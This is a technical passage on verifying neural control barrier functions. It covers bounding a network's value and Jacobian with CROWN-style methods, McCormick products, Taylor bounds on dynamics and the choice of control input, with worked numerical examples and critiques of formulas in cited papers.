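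The current tool, α,β-CROWN, computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA and won VNN-COMP, the competition for neural network verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2025. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that the tool tries α-CROWN first and uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones, only if the first bounds do not settle the question. When the tool splits on whether a ReLU neuron is on or off, it adds that condition to the backward substitution through a multiplier, the β in its name, which gradient descent adjusts together with the slopes. This removes the need to solve a linear program for each subproblem, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of subproblems at once.

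To bound B with the tool, the user writes the function as ordinary PyTorch code, specifies the box of inputs, and requests lower and upper bounds on the output. Li and colleagues demonstrate these steps on a small network that models a system's dynamics. The linear functions behind the two bounds are available as well. A verifier that only has to show B < 0 on a forbidden region needs only the upper bound. For the invariance condition, the linear functions are also useful because B appears there in a sum with the Lie derivative, and terms in x from the two parts can cancel as they do between neurons.

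## Bounding the network's Jacobian over the same ball

The invariance condition contains the Jacobian J(x) as well as the value B(x), so a verifier also needs lower and upper bounds on each partial derivative of the network that hold throughout the ball. The usual approach is to write the Jacobian as a product of matrices and bound the factors.

### The chain rule as a product

In the notation used for CROWN, layer k computes yₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ and zₖ = σ(yₖ), where σ is the activation function, and B(x) = yₘ. A small change in a neuron's input changes its output by σ'(y) times as much. Let Δₖ be the diagonal matrix that holds the derivatives σ'(y) of all the neurons in layer k. The chain rule then gives

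J(x) = Wₘ Δₘ₋₁ Wₘ₋₁ Δₘ₋₂ … Δ₁ W₁.

The weight matrices are constants, so the state affects the Jacobian only through the diagonal matrices. Multiplying from the left, as backpropagation does, starts with a row that has one entry per neuron in the last hidden layer and ends with a row that has one entry per state variable.

In the running example, W₂ = (1, −1) and both first-layer weights are 1, so the product is

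J(x) = tanh'(x + 1) − tanh'(x − 1), where tanh'(y) = 1 − tanh²(y).

The linear functions that CROWN has already computed for B bound its value but not its Jacobian J, because a function can rise and fall steeply between two lines that are close together. On the interval from 1.4 to 1.6, these linear functions have slopes −0.7589 and −0.7597, but J ranges from −0.8233 to −0.6898.

Standard CROWN does not bound the Jacobian, for two reasons. It has linear bounds on σ but not on σ'. It also assumes that each layer's pre-activations are linear in the previous layer's outputs, but the Jacobian of a network with two or more hidden layers multiplies derivatives that each vary with the input.

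### Intervals for each factor

The simplest method keeps a lower and an upper number for every entry of the running row.

1. Compute pre-activation bounds l and u for every neuron, with CROWN or interval bound propagation.
2. Find the smallest and largest value of σ' between l and u for each neuron.
3. Start with the row Wₘ, whose lower and upper bounds are equal.
4. Multiply each entry by its neuron's derivative. The new lower bound is the old one times the smallest derivative if the old one is positive, and times the largest derivative if it is negative. For the upper bound, use the largest derivative if the old bound is positive and the smallest if it is negative.
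5. Multiply by the weight matrix. A positive weight takes the lower bound of an entry to form the new lower bound, and a negative weight takes the upper bound. The new upper bound uses the opposite choices.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 down to the first layer.

Step 2 can be solved exactly for common activation functions. The derivative of ReLU is 1 for an active neuron, 0 for an inactive one and anywhere from 0 to 1 for an unstable one. The derivative of tanh peaks at 1 when y = 0 and decreases symmetrically on both sides. If the interval contains zero, the largest derivative is 1 and the smallest is at the endpoint farther from zero. Otherwise, the two endpoints give the extremes. *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses these formulas in a method called LightCROWN. The method replaces code that derived the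 range of σ' from linear relaxations, and it raised the verified rate in many of the paper's tests.

For other smooth activations, Zhang and colleagues evaluate σ' at both endpoints and wherever σ'' is zero between them, then take the smallest and largest values. They name Swish, y·sigmoid(y), as an example, but its derivative falls to about −0.1, and the rule in step 4, which LightCROWN also uses, assumes that derivatives are never negative. The rule still works with a single hidden layer, as in their experiments, because the entries of the starting row are exact, but it can fail in a deeper network. If an entry lies between 1 and 2 and the derivative between −0.1 and 0.5, the smallest product is −0.2, but the rule gives −0.1. Taking the smallest and largest of the four endpoint products fixes this.

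Once the pre-activation bounds are computed, the recursion takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradients. But like interval bound propagation, it ignores how the neurons depend on one another. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and so has slope 1, but on an interval around zero both neurons are unstable, and the method bounds the slope between 0 and 2. Splitting the interval at zero gives the exact slope on both halves.

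The loss can be much larger when derivatives multiply. Take the network N(x) = tanh(tanh(x) − 1), which has two hidden layers of one neuron each, on the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. Its Jacobian is pq, where

p = tanh'(tanh(x) − 1) and q = tanh'(x).

As x grows, p rises from 0.6962 to 0.8130 and q falls from 0.8556 to 0.7116. These changes nearly cancel, so the product stays between 0.5785 and 0.5987. Interval multiplication pairs the smallest p with the smallest q, although they occur at opposite ends of the range of x, and gives a range from 0.4954 to 0.6956. This is about ten times as wide as the product's true range, even though the ranges for p and q are exact.

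### Lines around the derivative

A bound that remains a function of the state can account for such cancellations. Constructing one first requires linear upper and lower bounds on σ' over each pre-activation interval.

Existing relaxations could in principle supply these lines, since CROWN can handle the tanh, the square and the subtraction that make up 1 − tanh²(y). Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found the result too loose and built lines for the whole derivative instead. For example, on the interval from 0 to 2, with a tangent to the square at the midpoint of tanh's range, the composed upper line starts at 1.23 for y = 0, where tanh' is 1, and ends at 0.30 for y = 2, where tanh' is 0.07. A line fitted directly to tanh' can start at 1.06 and meet the curve at y = 2.

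Their rules depend on the bell's inflection points, which for tanh' are at y ≈ ±0.66. The bell is concave between these points and convex outside them. Suppose l + u ≥ 0; the other case is its mirror image.

- If the interval lies between −0.66 and 0.66, the chord is the lower line and any tangent in the interval can be the upper one.
- If l ≥ 0.66, the chord is the upper line and any tangent in the interval can be the lower one.
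- If l < 0.66 < u, both lines need a search. For the upper line, find the point d ≥ 0 where a line through the right end of the graph touches the curve. Any tangent between 0 and d is valid, and the chord replaces it if l ≥ d. For the lower line, find the point d' in the right-hand tail where a line through the left end touches the curve. Any tangent between d' and u is valid, and the chord replaces it if u ≤ d'.

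The same rules work for the sigmoid, whose derivative is also bell-shaped. Vertovec and colleagues use a simpler method for mixed intervals. They give both lines the slope of the chord, then shift one down and the other up until each just touches the curve. For an unstable ReLU neuron, the derivative jumps from 0 to 1, and they bound it with the constants 0 and 1. With one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, these linear bounds are therefore no tighter than interval bounds.

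### Products and the McCormick inequalities

The product of two varying quantities also needs linear bounds. Suppose p lies between pL and pU, and q lies between qL and qU. Then p − pL and q − qL are both non-negative, and so is their product. Multiplying out (p − pL)(q − qL) ≥ 0 gives a lower bound on pq that is linear in p and q. The other three pairs of limits work in the same way, and together they give the McCormick inequalities:

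pq ≥ qL·p + pL·q − pL·qL

pq ≥ qU·p + pU·q − pU·qU

pq ≤ qL·p + pU·q − pU·qL

pq ≤ qU·p + pL·q − pL·qU

Both lower bounds hold everywhere, so any weighted average of them is also a lower bound. Vertovec and colleagues multiply the first by a weight η between 0 and 1 and the second by 1 − η, and do the same with the two upper bounds. They set η = ½ throughout and mention that η could instead be optimized by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does with the ReLU slopes.

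The error of the first inequality is exactly (p − pL)(q − qL), which can be as large as the product of the two ranges' widths. With η = ½, the largest possible error is half that. Halving both widths divides the largest possible error by four, so splitting a region helps a lot with products.

For the network N, the linear lower bound on pq comes from three steps. The chord gives q ≥ 0.8556 − 0.7203(x − 0.4). The chord of tanh', combined with the lower line for the inner tanh, gives p ≥ 0.6962 + 0.5837(x − 0.4). Inserting both into the first McCormick inequality, where the coefficients of p and q are positive, yields

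pq ≥ 0.5957 − 0.0862(x − 0.4).

The rise of p cancels most of the fall of q. The minimum of this line is 0.5785, at x = 0.6, which is the true minimum. The second inequality gives the same line here, so η doesn't affect the lower bound, though it does affect the upper bound.

| Method for the slope of N on [0.4, 0.6] | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range | 0.5785 | 0.5987 |
| Intervals | 0.4954 | 0.6956 |
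| McCormick, η = ½ | 0.5785 | 0.6096 |
| McCormick, better of the two upper bounds | 0.5785 | 0.6012 |

The full method of Vertovec and colleagues applies this step layer by layer, starting at the output. When it reaches layer k, it already has linear bounds on the product of all factors from the output down to layer k + 1, as functions of that layer's inputs yₖ₊₁. It rewrites these bounds as functions of yₖ, using the linear activation bounds from CROWN's forward pass. It then multiplies by the factor of layer k, using a McCormick relaxation for each pair of entries and replacing both entries with their linear bounds. After the first layer, substituting the exact relation y₁ = W₁x + b₁ gives lower and upper bounds on each entry of the Jacobian that are linear in the state x.

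This takes more work than the interval recursion because, for a layer of n neurons, every entry of the running row now has a coefficient for each of the n inputs. Combining the row with the next layer therefore takes on the order of n³ multiplications instead of n². These operations are matrix products, so a graphics processor can carry them out for many regions at once.

When a line bounding tanh'(yₖ₊₁) has a negative slope, a lower bound on the derivative requires an upper bound on yₖ₊₁. The formula in the appendix of Vertovec and colleagues' paper uses the lower bound on yₖ₊₁ whatever the slope, which is valid only for non-negative slopes. For tanh'(tanh x) on the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.8138 at x = 0.5, where the true value is 0.8135. The difference is tiny, but it makes the bound unsound, and the slope of tanh' is negative for every neuron with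 a positive input. The error may be in the printed formula but not in the code. To be sound, an implementation based on the paper needs to choose the bound on yₖ₊₁ by the sign of the slope.

### Gradient nodes in the computation graph

α,β-CROWN obtains linear bounds on the Jacobian without a separate recursion. As Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial, the program walks backwards through the computation graph of B and attaches a new node to each operation for its local derivative. The new nodes multiply and add these derivatives as the chain rule prescribes, and the extended graph outputs the Jacobian. The ordinary bound propagation then runs on this graph. It needs only a relaxation for each new kind of node: the lines for σ' and the McCormick inequalities for the products.

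For N, the extended graph keeps the original nodes for the inner tanh, the subtraction of 1 and the outer tanh. It adds a node for tanh' at each of the two pre-activations and a node that multiplies the results. Backward substitution starts at the product and reaches x by two paths, one through q and the other through p and the inner tanh. The coefficients from the two paths add up at x, which produces the cancellation that interval multiplication misses.

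The idea goes back to *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022). A local Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change within a region. For a differentiable scalar function on a ball, the smallest such constant is the largest dual norm of the Jacobian there. The paper adds a second part to the network's graph, which computes the Jacobian and then its norm, so that the norm can be bounded.

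Their networks used ReLU, for which they found a particularly tight way to handle the products. Let J be an entry of the running row with bounds L < 0 < U, and multiply it by the derivative δ of an unstable neuron, which may be anything from 0 to 1. The product δJ then lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). The upper limit is itself a ReLU function of J, so the usual line above ReLU bounds it, and a mirrored version bounds the lower limit:

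L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ δJ ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

Shi and colleagues prove that, at every point strictly between L and U, these two lines are the tightest linear bounds in J that hold for every δ between 0 and 1. With L = −1 and U = 2, the upper line gives 0.67 at J = 0, while an interval bound gives 2.

The same upper line follows from a weighted average of the McCormick inequalities. With p = J and q = δ, they are δJ ≤ Uδ and δJ ≤ J − L + Lδ. If we give the first a weight of −L/(U − L) and the second the remaining weight, the δ terms on the right cancel, leaving U(J − L)/(U − L). For L = −1 and U = 2, the first weight is ⅓, so the fixed choice of ½ is slightly worse. This suggests that optimising η is worthwhile when many neurons are unstable.

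Including the final norm in the computation graph can also tighten the bound. Suppose the Jacobian has two entries, t and 1 − t, with t between 0 and 1. The sum of their absolute values is always 1. Bounding the entries separately and adding the maxima gives 2, whereas linear bounds on the sum give 1 because the terms in t cancel.

This method requires more bound propagation. The products need bounds L and U for every entry of every intermediate row, and the program finds these by starting a backward pass at that entry, as it does for pre-activation bounds. On a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, Shi and colleagues' method took 5 seconds per image, compared with 0.2 seconds for RecurJac, an older interval method, but its average bound on the Lipschitz constant was 688, compared with 1,091. Splitting on unstable neurons, which fixes their derivatives at 0 or 1, lowered the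 bound to 397 and raised the time to 52 seconds. On a convolutional network, the new method was faster, at 8 seconds compared with 115, because the RecurJac code had to convert the convolutions into large dense matrices.

The bounds can be compared with the exact Lipschitz constant only on small networks. For a network with 32 neurons per hidden layer, mixed-integer programming found the exact constant, 12.13, in 16 seconds. Shi and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 12.28 without splitting, while multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, the crudest valid method, gave 24.31. With 64 neurons per layer, mixed-integer programming had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

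In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues extended this framework to smooth activations with bell-shaped relaxations. They used these relaxations to verify Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles at an equilibrium by decreasing along its trajectories. This decrease condition also contains a Jacobian multiplied by the dynamics. They report that the many multiplications are the main obstacle in higher dimensions because linear relaxations fit products poorly. Their verifier took about 4 seconds on each two-dimensional system, but 21 hours on a four-dimensional cart-pole system.

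For barrier functions, one graph can contain B, its Jacobian and the dynamics, so terms in x from all three can cancel before the program computes the final minimum.

### The Jacobian of the running example

On the interval from 1.4 to 1.6, the neurons of the running example have inputs from 2.4 to 2.6 and from 0.4 to 0.6. The exact ranges of their derivatives are [0.0218, 0.0324] and [0.7116, 0.8556]. The second neuron has weight −1 in the output, so the interval recursion subtracts its largest derivative to get the lower bound and its smallest to get the upper bound:

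0.0218 − 0.8556 = −0.8338 and 0.0324 − 0.7116 = −0.6792.

The first neuron is in the convex tail of the bell, and the second is in the concave middle. With tangents at the midpoints, the linear bounds are as follows.

| Derivative | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| tanh'(x + 1) | tangent: 0.02659 − 0.05247(x − 1.5) | chord: 0.02710 − 0.05280(x − 1.5) |
| tanh'(x − 1) | chord: 0.78361 − 0.72031(x − 1.5) | tangent: 0.78645 − 0.72686(x − 1.5) |

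The upper bound on J combines the upper line of the first derivative with the lower line of the second, and the lower bound does the reverse:

−0.7599 + 0.6744(x − 1.5) ≤ J(x) ≤ −0.7565 + 0.6675(x − 1.5).

There is only one hidden layer, so no product of changing quantities occurs and the graph-based method gives the same two functions.

| Method | Lower bound on J | Upper bound on J | Excess width |
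|---|---|---|---|
| Exact range | −0.8233 | −0.6898 | 0 |
| Linear bounds | −0.8273 | −0.6898 | 0.0040 |
| Interval recursion | −0.8338 | −0.6792 | 0.0211 |

The linear bounds have about a fifth of the excess width. Moving both tangents to the left ends of their intervals would make the lower bound exact as well. Zhang and colleagues state that LightCROWN's Jacobian bounds are tighter than CROWN's, but their baseline also ended by multiplying intervals. Here LightCROWN gives the same result as the interval recursion, because the derivative ranges are exact and the remaining looseness comes from combining them.

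All three ranges exclude zero. The edge of the safe set at x ≈ 1.53 lies in this interval, so the bounds also prove that the gradient is nonzero there, as Nagumo's condition requires.

### From a Jacobian bound to a bound on the value

A bound on the Jacobian also limits the value. Let x₀ be the centre of the ball and x any other state in it. The straight segment between them stays in the ball, and by the mean value theorem it contains a point c with

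B(x) − B(x₀) = J(c)(x − x₀).

The distance from x to x₀ is at most the radius r, so Hölder's inequality gives

|B(x) − B(x₀)| ≤ r · M,

where M is an upper bound on the dual norm of the Jacobian throughout the ball. Given lower and upper bounds for each entry of J, one can take the larger absolute value of the two for every entry and compute the dual norm of the resulting row. On a box with half-widths r₁, r₂ and so on, the right side becomes r₁M₁ + r₂M₂ + …, where Mᵢ is the largest absolute value allowed for entry i. For ReLU networks the argument still works if the derivative at a kink may take any value between 0 and 1.

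In the running example, the interval recursion gives M = 0.8338, and B(1.5) = 0.0245. The value therefore stays within 0.0834 of 0.0245, in the range [−0.0589, 0.1079]. CROWN's direct range, [−0.0517, 0.1040], is tighter at both ends. The enclosure allows for B changing at rate M in either direction all the way from the centre, while CROWN's lines follow the actual slope more closely.

Verifiers originally bounded Jacobians for this purpose. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which introduced Fast-Lin, also contains a method called Fast-Lip. Fast-Lip takes neuron bounds from Fast-Lin, bounds the gradient layer by layer, and converts the largest dual norm into a distance within which a classifier's answer cannot change. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) presents the gradient step as interval arithmetic on the chain rule.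 *RecurJac* (2018) extended Jacobian bounding to a wide range of activation functions, with a recursion that bounds every entry from both sides. Shi and colleagues later showed that RecurJac is a special case of their graph-based method that uses constants instead of sloping lines wherever an entry of the running row may have either sign.

For the barrier function, Fast-Lip's calculation divides the value at the centre by M. This gives 0.0245/0.8338 = 0.0294, so B is positive at every state within 0.0294 of x = 1.5. The actual distance to the edge of the safe set is 0.0327. The calculated distance is valid only if it is no larger than the radius of the ball on which M holds, which is 0.1 here.

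Checking a centre and extending the result to its ball is useful in some situations, even with CROWN available. One Jacobian bound on a large region can be reused for many centres inside it, and each centre then requires only one ordinary evaluation of the network. The forbidden interval from 2 to 3 needs only one centre, x = 2.5. The interval recursion bounds J between −0.419 and −0.061 on this interval, so within 0.5 of the centre the value can exceed B(2.5) = −0.407 by at most 0.209. B therefore stays below −0.19, which proves the separation condition on the whole interval. With the global Lipschitz constant of 2, a sample at 2.5 covered only the states within 0.2 of it.

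If the bounds show that an entry of the Jacobian is negative throughout a box, B falls as that state variable grows. If every entry has a fixed sign, the largest and smallest values of B on the box occur at two opposite corners, so evaluating the network there gives its exact range. Between 1.4 and 1.6 the Jacobian is negative, so evaluating B at the two ends gives its exact range, which is tighter than CROWN's result with midpoint tangents. Shi and colleagues similarly used the signs of Jacobian bounds to prove that a network's predicted chance of a high income rises with features such as age. They proved this for age on 40 per cent of the test cases, compared with 32 per cent using RecurJac's looser bounds.

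The mean-value enclosure also improves quickly as balls shrink. The table compares the excess width of three bounds on B around x = 1.5.

| Bound on B | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 0.0040 | 0.00004 |
| Mean-value enclosure | 0.0150 | 0.00016 |
| Interval bound propagation | 0.0107 | 0.00106 |

At radius 0.1 the mean-value enclosure is the widest of the three. When the radius falls by a factor of ten, the excess of interval bound propagation also falls by a factor of ten, while that of the other two falls by a factor of about a hundred. This is because the Jacobian varies less on a smaller ball, so the error in M shrinks along with r, and their product shrinks by both factors. A verifier that already has the Jacobian bounds for the invariance condition can compute the mean-value enclosure with little extra computation and intersect it with its existing bounds on B.

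Extending the invariance condition from a centre to a ball is harder. The condition contains J, so the mean value theorem would require a bound on how fast J changes, and hence on the network's second derivatives. In a ReLU network, J jumps at the kinks, so no such bound exists on a ball that contains a jump. Verifiers therefore usually bound B and J over the whole region and combine these bounds with the dynamics.

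## Checking the barrier inequality on one region

CROWN and its extensions supply bounds on B and its Jacobian J. To reach a verdict on a region, the verifier also has to bound the dynamics, multiply them by the Jacobian and deal with the control input. It needs a lower bound, valid at every state in the region, on

J(x)(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)).

If this bound is non-negative for an allowed u, the region passes.

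The barrier inequality does not need to be checked on regions outside the safe set. In any other region, α(B(x)) is non-negative wherever B(x) ≥ 0, so the region passes for every choice of α if the Lie derivative alone has a non-negative lower bound.

### Linear bounds on the dynamics

In the running example x' = −x, so the dynamics are already linear. The pendulum's are not, because they contain 9.81 sin θ. A first-order Taylor expansion around the centre c of the region replaces each component of f by its tangent and a remainder:

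f(x) = f(c) + ∇f(c)(x − c) + R(x).

The proof must account for R, because the tangent alone only approximates f. If f is twice continuously differentiable, then by Taylor's theorem R(x) is half the sum of Hᵢⱼ(xᵢ − cᵢ)(xⱼ − cⱼ) over all pairs of state variables, where Hᵢⱼ are the second derivatives of f at some point between c and x. The point is unknown, but it lies in the region, so bounds on the second derivatives over the region give bounds on R. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a certified first-order Taylor expansion, which consists of the tangent and a box that contains every possible remainder.

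For the pendulum with θ between 0.1 and 0.3, the expansion around 0.2 is

9.81 sin θ = 1.949 + 9.614(θ − 0.2) + R, with R = −½ · 9.81 sin ξ · (θ − 0.2)².

Here ξ is the unknown point. On this interval sin ξ is positive and at most 0.2955, and the squared distance is at most 0.01, so R lies between −0.0145 and 0. The tangent is therefore the upper linear bound, and the tangent minus 0.0145 is the lower bound. On an interval half as wide around the same centre, the gap between the bounds would be about a quarter as large.

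Zhang and colleagues also expand around the midpoint, but they bound the remainder by ±½MD², where D is the length of the box's diagonal and M is an upper bound on the size of the matrix of second derivatives. For the pendulum, with angular velocity ω between −0.1 and 0.1, this formula gives ±0.116, a band 16 times as wide as the one above. The formula uses the whole diagonal, although no state is farther than half of it from the midpoint, and this alone widens the band by a factor of four. It also includes the width in ω, although the dynamics are linear in ω, and does not use the sign of the second derivative.

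Vertovec and colleagues expand around the centre of a simplex. In the appendix of their preprint, they calculate the lower limit of the remainder by multiplying the smallest value of a quadratic term by the smallest second derivative, and the upper limit by multiplying the two largest values. When the second derivatives are negative, as for the sine here, the lower limit can exceed the upper one. Using the smallest and largest of the four possible products instead gives valid limits.

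If the dynamics are a neural network, CROWN bounds them directly. If f has no formula that can be differentiated twice, a local Lipschitz constant still gives a band, but a cruder one. Mathiesen and colleagues developed their expansions to prove that a network N stays within ε of known dynamics at every state in a region. A barrier verifier can then use N in place of f and treat the difference as a disturbance, which lowers the Lie derivative by at most ε(|J₁| + |J₂| + …). In the running example on [1.4, 1.6], where |J| is at most 0.834, a disturbance of up to 0.1 would lower the Lie derivative by at most 0.0834.

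α,β-CROWN does without a Taylor expansion and bounds each operation in the dynamics separately. For the sine between 0.1 and 0.3, it can use the chord as the lower line. After multiplication by 9.81, the chord is less than 0.0099 below the curve, compared with up to 0.0145 for the lowered tangent. For a long formula such as the cart-pole's, with its quotients of sines and cosines, the errors of many separate operations add up, whereas a Taylor expansion has one remainder for the whole formula but requires limits on its second derivatives.

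### Multiplying intervals

With the input u fixed, the complete dynamics are F(x) = f(x) + g(x)u, and the Lie derivative is the sum of the products JᵢFᵢ over the state variables. The simplest way to find a lower bound for one product is to take the range of each factor, multiply their endpoints in all four combinations and keep the smallest result. The sum of these minima is a lower bound on the Lie derivative.

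In the running example, F is −x, which lies between −1.6 and −1.4, and the interval recursion bounds J between −0.8338 and −0.6792. The smallest product is 1.4 × 0.6792 = 0.951. That product pairs x = 1.4 with a value of J that corresponds to x near 1.6. Interval multiplication loses the dependence between the factors and between the products for different state variables.

A common way of coding the multiplication loses more than that. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign convention, so they need an upper bound on the product. They split each factor into a positive part p⁺ = max(p, 0) and a negative part p⁻ = min(p, 0). For p between pL and pU, and q between qL and qU, their formula is

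pq ≤ pU⁺qU⁺ + pL⁺qU⁻ + pU⁻qL⁺ + pL⁻qL⁻.

If two factors both lie between −1 and 1, their product never exceeds 1, but the formula gives an upper bound of 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2. It adds the product when both factors are 1 (the first term) to the product when both are −1 (the last term), which cannot happen at the same time. In the convention used here, the corresponding lower bound is −2 instead of −1.

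The formula is sound, and it is exact for intervals if at least one factor has a fixed sign. Zhang and colleagues present it as the worst case for each component, but it is not when both factors' ranges contain zero. This often happens near states where one variable is barely changing and B is nearly flat in that variable. Taking the largest of the four endpoint products gives the exact worst case and is no harder to compute.

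### Keeping the dynamics as a function of the state

Hu and colleagues keep more information by replacing only the Jacobian J with constant bounds and leaving the dynamics as a function of the state x. Their method is for ReLU networks, where the usual bounds on an unstable neuron's derivative are the constants 0 and 1, so the resulting bounds on J are also constant.

Suppose first that F(x) is exactly linear and J lies between JL and JU. At a given state, the worst case for one component is JL·F(x) if F(x) is positive and JU·F(x) if it is negative. This is a function of x with at most one kink, and it can be written with ReLU neurons. If the dynamics have a Taylor remainder, two linear functions FL(x) and FU(x) take the place of F(x), and the lower bound on the component becomes

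JL⁺FL(x)⁺ + JU⁺FL(x)⁻ + JL⁻FU(x)⁺ + JU⁻FU(x)⁻.

This is the same four-term formula as before, adapted to give a lower bound. It causes much less extra loss here, because that loss arises only at states where FL(x) is negative and FU(x) is positive, so the remainder leaves the sign of the dynamics undetermined. In their experiments section, Zhang and colleagues also describe dynamics bounds that are linear in x. The loss is equally limited in that case.

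The whole procedure for one box has four steps.

1. Fix the control input, as described below.
2. Compute linear bounds on the dynamics with that input from a Taylor expansion.
3. Compute constant bounds on each entry of the Jacobian.
4. Write the four-term expression as a small ReLU network, add αB(x), which is also a ReLU network, and run CROWN on the sum.

The last step lets terms from the dynamics cancel with terms from B. The running example has tanh neurons, but the idea works for any constant bounds on J. Since J is at most −0.6792, the Lie derivative is at least 0.6792x. On its own this has the minimum 0.951, at x = 1.4, so nothing has improved yet. CROWN's lower line for B is 0.0242 − 0.7597(x − 1.5), which is smallest at the other end. With α(s) = s, the sum is

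1.0430 − 0.0805(x − 1.5),

and its minimum is 1.035. Adding the two separate minima would give only 0.899.

The method loses the dependence of J on the state, and also the dependence of the entries of J on one another. An example from Hu and colleagues' paper, translated to the sign convention used here, shows how much the second loss can matter. A cart has position x₁ and velocity x₂, and its acceleration u may be anything from −1 to 1. The candidate is

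B(x) = 0.05 − ReLU(√2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(√2x₁ − x₂),

and the box has x₁ between −0.1 and 0 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. Both neurons are unstable, so ∂B/∂x₂ could have either sign. With u = −1, the product (∂B/∂x₂)u could be as low as −1, and the check is inconclusive. Hu and colleagues split the box at x₂ = 0 and choose a new input for each half.

On the half with x₂ ≥ 0, the second neuron is off. If δ is the derivative of the first, the Jacobian is (−√2δ, −δ). With u = −1 the Lie derivative is

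−√2δx₂ + δ = δ(1 − √2x₂),

which is never negative, because x₂ is at most 0.1. But the constant bounds treat the two entries of the Jacobian as unrelated. They allow δ = 1 in the first term and δ = 0 in the second, so the lower bound is −0.141, and the box needs another split.

A computation graph can avoid this split because both entries come from the same node. One of the two McCormick lower bounds for −√2δx₂ is −0.141δ. Backward substitution adds the δ from the other term to get 0.859δ, which is at least 0. The other McCormick lower bound is −√2x₂, so the δ terms no longer combine and the final lower bound is again −0.141.

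The method also requires the inequality to hold throughout each box that covers the boundary, including where B is negative and a larger α makes the inequality harder to satisfy. On the half of the cart's box with x₂ ≤ 0, the input u = 1 gives a Lie derivative of at least 0, which satisfies the inequality at every state in the safe set. But B falls to −0.05 at one corner, so with α(s) = 0.5s the lower bound on the inequality's left side is −0.025. The box fails only because of states outside the safe set, where the invariance condition doesn't apply.

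### Keeping both factors as functions of the state

For smooth networks, the bounds on J can also be linear in the state x. Vertovec and colleagues apply the McCormick inequalities to each product Jᵢfᵢ, then replace both factors with their linear bounds. As in CROWN, they use a factor's lower bound if its coefficient is positive and its upper bound if it is negative. This gives a single linear lower bound on the Lie derivative. The bound keeps the linear part of each factor's dependence on x, so a rise in one factor can offset a fall in the other.

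In the running example the linear bounds put J between −0.8273 and −0.6898, and −x lies between −1.6 and −1.4. The McCormick inequality that uses both lower limits is

−xJ ≥ 0.8273x − 1.6J − 1.3237.

The coefficient of J is negative, so J's upper line, −0.7565 + 0.6675(x − 1.5), goes in. This gives

−xJ ≥ 1.1277 − 0.2407(x − 1.5).

The inequality that uses both upper limits gives 1.1281 − 0.2448(x − 1.5). Vertovec and colleagues use a fixed weight of ½, which averages the two inequalities and gives 1.1279 − 0.2427(x − 1.5). At x = 1.6, this average reaches its minimum of 1.104, which equals the true minimum of the Lie derivative to three decimal places.

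The last step adds α times the lower line for B. The resulting linear function is smallest at a corner of the simplex, so the region passes if the function is non-negative at every corner. If it is negative at some corners, the region still passes if no state in it makes the function negative while the upper line for B is non-negative. The verifier can search for such a state with a small linear program.

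The table compares the methods on [1.4, 1.6], with α(s) = s. The second row shows the result of applying Hu and colleagues' treatment of the dynamics to the tanh network.

| Method | What remains a function of x | Lower bound on the Lie derivative | Lower bound on the left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval multiplication | Nothing | 0.951 | 0.899 |
| Constant J, linear dynamics | Dynamics and B | 0.951 | 1.035 |
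| McCormick | J, dynamics and B | 1.104 | 1.052 |
| Exact minimum | | 1.104 | 1.056 |

The remaining gap in the McCormick row comes from the lower line for B. On this region, the Lie derivative and B are both smallest at x = 1.6, so adding their exact minima would give the exact minimum of the sum. Farther inside the safe set, this method gives a bound that is much too low. Between x = 0.5 and x = 1, the Lie derivative rises from 0.303 to 0.929 while B falls from 0.867 to 0.464, so adding their exact minima gives 0.767, but the sum's actual minimum is 1.170.

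### Choosing the control input

The running example has no control input, but most systems of interest do. For these systems, the invariance condition requires a suitable input u at every state, which may differ between states. A verifier often searches for a single u that works at all states in the region. This requirement is stronger, so the method is sound but may fail to prove the condition even when it holds.

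Suppose the Lie derivative is −0.5|x| + ux, where x and u both lie between −1 and 1. Using u = 1 for positive x and u = −1 for negative x gives 0.5|x|, which is never negative. No single input keeps the Lie derivative nonnegative across the whole interval, because u = 0 gives −0.5 at both ends and any other input gives a lower value at one of them. If the interval is split at x = 0, u = 1 works on the right half and u = −1 works on the left.

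To bound the effect of the input, let vⱼ(x) be the j-th entry of J(x)g(x). It measures how much the Lie derivative changes per unit of the input uⱼ. For the pendulum there is one input, and v is ∂B/∂ω. Suppose vⱼ lies between a lower bound vL and an upper bound vU, which may be numbers or linear functions of x. For a fixed input,

- vⱼuⱼ ≥ vL·uⱼ if uⱼ is positive;
- vⱼuⱼ ≥ vU·uⱼ if uⱼ is negative.

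Multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality, which is why the second case needs the upper bound.

The formula for the control term in Vertovec and colleagues' preprint appears not to account for this reversal. It uses the larger of vL times the smallest input and vL times the largest input as a lower bound on the best achievable value. Suppose vL = −1, the true v is 0, and u can be anything from −1 to 1. The formula gives max(1, −1) = 1, but the best achievable value is 0 because no input has any effect. A verifier that used this formula could report a false condition as proved.

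If the smallest input is negative and the largest is positive, a correct version takes the larger of vU times the smallest input and vL times the largest input. The larger of two linear functions is generally not linear, so a method that needs one linear function for the region must use one of the two.

The mistake may be only in the printed formula, and the code may use the correct bounds. Only two of the paper's six benchmarks, a two-dimensional system and the cart-pole, have a control input, so the results for the other four don't depend on the formula.

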